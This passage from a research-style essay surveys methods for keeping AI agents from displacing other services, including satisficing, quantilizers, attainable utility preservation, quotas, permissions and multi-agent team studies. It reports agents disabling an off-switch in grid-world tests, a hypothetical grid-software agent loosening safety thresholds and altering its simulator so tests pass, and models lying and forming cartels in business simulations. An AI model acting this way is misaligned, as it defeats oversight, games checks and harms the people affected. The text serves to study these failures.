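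Designers must also decide whether the task or the constraint comes first. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts its method with earlier work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, who let an agent sacrifice only a set amount of task performance to reduce side effects. If that amount is 5% and sparing the neighbour would reduce performance by 10%, the agent does not spare the neighbour. The 2026 paper reverses the order, so the agent pursues its objective only through actions acceptable to those they affect. The agent on the shared server would then sometimes have to miss its target.

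### Stopping at the threshold

Designers can weaken the fourth condition by giving no reward for performance beyond the target. The agent can then satisfice, the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that reaches a set level instead of looking for the best one. Satisficing reduces the gain from displacement, but only if the level is realistic. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) reports that a satisficing learner's exploration does not settle when the level is too high. On the shared server, tightening the target from 300 milliseconds to 40 would raise the extra capacity the agent needs from 2 requests a second to 67, which is more than the neighbour's entire load.

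*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops a similar design for several measures at once. The agent aims to bring its expected results within an acceptable range, then uses safety and performance criteria to choose among the ways of doing so. In the queue example, adding capacity and blocking the neighbour's requests both meet the target, so this design would help if one of the criteria favours the harmless method.

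A related design, the quantilizer, ranks ordinary actions by expected score and picks at random from the top few per cent. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the actions that engineers normally take would displace a neighbour. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing displacement in each decision, even if displacement had the highest score. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one displacement could still reach 63%.

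### Attainable utility preservation

Another approach penalises an agent for changing what it could achieve if it had other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call this attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies n auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the penalty for taking action a in state s is

penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

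The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Q₁(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect under the first auxiliary goal if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent's adjusted reward is

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the reward for its actual task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale is usually the sum of the values for doing nothing.

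Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 4 and 6 to the agent if it does nothing, and extra computing power would raise them to 5 and 8. The penalty is 1 + 2 = 3, which is divided by a scale of 10 and multiplied by λ. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses 0.2 points. The method directly addresses instrumental convergence because increases count as much as decreases, so acquiring a resource that would help with most goals changes most of the terms in the sum.

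However, the agent loses the same 0.2 points whether it buys the computing power or takes the same amount from a neighbour, because the formula uses only the agent's own prospects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* makes the same criticism, and this problem was part of why Alamdari and colleagues used other agents' rewards instead. Auxiliary goals that depend on the neighbour's service could make the penalty differ between the two cases, but the designers would have to know which services matter.

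Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

| Test | Side effect | Ordinary agent | Agent with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed |
| Correction | Disabling its off-switch | Failed | Passed |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passed | Passed |
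| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed |

The last two tests check that the penalty does not create new problems. In one variant, the agent compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. It rescued the vase for the reward, then put it back on the conveyor belt to cancel the penalty. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment fixed this. Another variant, which penalised only decreases in the agent's ability to pursue its goals, failed the off-switch test because avoiding shutdown increases that ability.

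The agent that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared acting with doing nothing for only one step, so it missed most of the delayed effect. With λ above 1, that version never reached its goal.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to a video game with billions of possible states and used a single, automatically generated auxiliary goal. The results varied by task. In the task with the most unpredictable changes, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. In another, it had 63% of the side effects but earned less reward, and in a third it avoided only a quarter of them. When the researchers made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving. In *Calibrating Conservatism for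 Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjusted the strength of a similar penalty according to the losses observed so far.

These experiments provide reasonable evidence that a general penalty can reduce accidental damage in simulations. None of them involved programs competing for computing power, so they provide little evidence about displacement.

### Harms that designers do not foresee

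Prices and limits cover only the harms that somebody thought to include. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is to have few outages and to pass regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The designers could forbid both actions once they knew about them, but there are too many other possibilities to list in advance.

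The paper proves a version of this for agents that know their environment well and pursue a fixed objective based only on outcomes. Under its assumptions, the number of bits of information the designers must supply to make the objective safe is at least

K / p

where K grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The quantity p is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, taken for whichever outcome is easiest to attain. If p is one in a million, the designers need at least a million times K bits. Naming one safe outcome is not enough because it will probably be out of reach, so the objective has to contain a long list of alternatives.

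The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome does not help to predict the value of any other. This is unrealistic, since someone who knows that an outage on Tuesday was bad can infer that an outage on Wednesday would be bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes with equal value and argue that p may stay just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. Their argument is plausible for some environments, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

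They suggest two ways to address the problem. The first is to limit the agent's capability, for example by stopping its training early or keeping its behaviour close to that of an earlier model. This weakens the third condition, and they prove that a suitably limited agent can do better than an uninformed one even with very little information about what people want. The second is to keep correcting the objective as the agent works, which helps most when mistakes are reversible. For example, a team can rerun a job that an agent stopped, but it may not be able to recover the data the job had produced.

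The objection is also weaker for displacement than for harms in general, because people already foresee displacement. If the objective includes the neighbour's response times, designers need not list every way of slowing the neighbour down. The objective covers even methods nobody has thought of, as long as their effects appear in the measurements. This approach does not protect users who have no measured target.

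### Isolation, quotas and permissions

Administrators can remove the second condition by making displacement impossible. Isolation gives programs separate machines or separate shares of a machine. Per-agent quotas cap what each agent may use, and limited permissions restrict which programs, files and settings it may change. These measures work whatever the agent's goal is, so they are useful when nobody knows what goal it learned in training.

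AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business that was current in 2026, recommends three measures. Companies should run user-facing agents and background agents on separate infrastructure, so that neither group can use the other's resources. Because all of a customer's agents draw on the same allowance of language-model capacity, companies should also track each agent's use and set policies on which models it may call. They can buy a fixed amount of capacity for agents that must respond quickly. The guidance gives no figures on how well these measures work, and two background agents on the same infrastructure could still take resources from each other.

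Isolating the services from each other takes more capacity for the same response time. If an administrator splits the shared server so that each service has spare capacity of 4 requests a second, instead of sharing 8, the 95th percentile response time doubles to 749 milliseconds for both. Meeting a 300-millisecond target would take a total capacity of about 112 requests a second on separate servers, compared with 102 on a shared one.

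Per-agent quotas can also remove the incentive to flood a queue. If each agent may start one job a minute, an agent that asks 30 times a second still starts only one. But equal quotas don't account for urgency. If four users split 100 million tokens equally, a vital job that needs 40 million cannot run, even if the other three users have only trivial work. Agents therefore need a way to request more, for example from an administrator who can move unused allowances between users.

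*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes research systems that enforce permissions from outside the model. One gives each tool call only the access it needs, and another blocks actions that are hard to reverse. A widely used standard for connecting agents to tools lets developers label a tool as destructive, but this is a weaker safeguard because the specification describes the label as advisory and an agent can ignore it.

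Permissions work best if the agent asks for help when it reaches a limit. The same paper reports that none of its trained models learned to ask for clarification in tasks with an ambiguous contact. An agent that seldom asks may fail at a task an administrator would have helped with, and its operators may respond by giving it wider permissions than it needs.

### Teams of agents

Even if every agent has a good objective, a team of them may behave badly. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that groups do not necessarily share the safety properties of their members. Anderson also describes a trade-off in training between agents that resist exploitation but may become too aggressive and agents that cooperate readily but may collude. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed Claude's lies and cartels in Vending-Bench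 Arena partly to training against hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out for Opus 4.8. However, Opus 4.8 still formed cartels in some of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested ways to make teams behave as safely as single agents. Each software team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model, and the researchers tested five models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, which meant the agents had to choose between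 safety and cost.

The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams built on Mythos Preview than for the same model alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one task therefore poorly predicted how a team built on it would behave on another.

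The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average improvement in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

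The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system and authorised to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work and gave to every coder with their part of it. Using both was the most reliable arrangement. The gains from group chat on the sepsis task and from the safety lead alone on the recommender were not statistically significant.

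Mutual critique did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were separate agents, fellow coders or the manager, even when their instructions emphasised safety. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the system's safety was also ineffective.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap, though the researchers caution that this is not a causal estimate. For the recommender, the figure was only 16% and not statistically significant. The document seems to have worked instead by making the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program.

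The agents in these teams shared a goal and did not compete for resources, so the study is only indirect evidence about displacement. It is most relevant to cases where an agent notices a neighbour's service failing and treats this as somebody else's problem. A safety lead responsible for every service might step in, as the lead did for the Claude teams in *Worse Together*. But that lead could change any file, which conflicts with the advice to limit permissions. A company could resolve the conflict by giving the lead authority over its own team's work but no access to other teams' machines.
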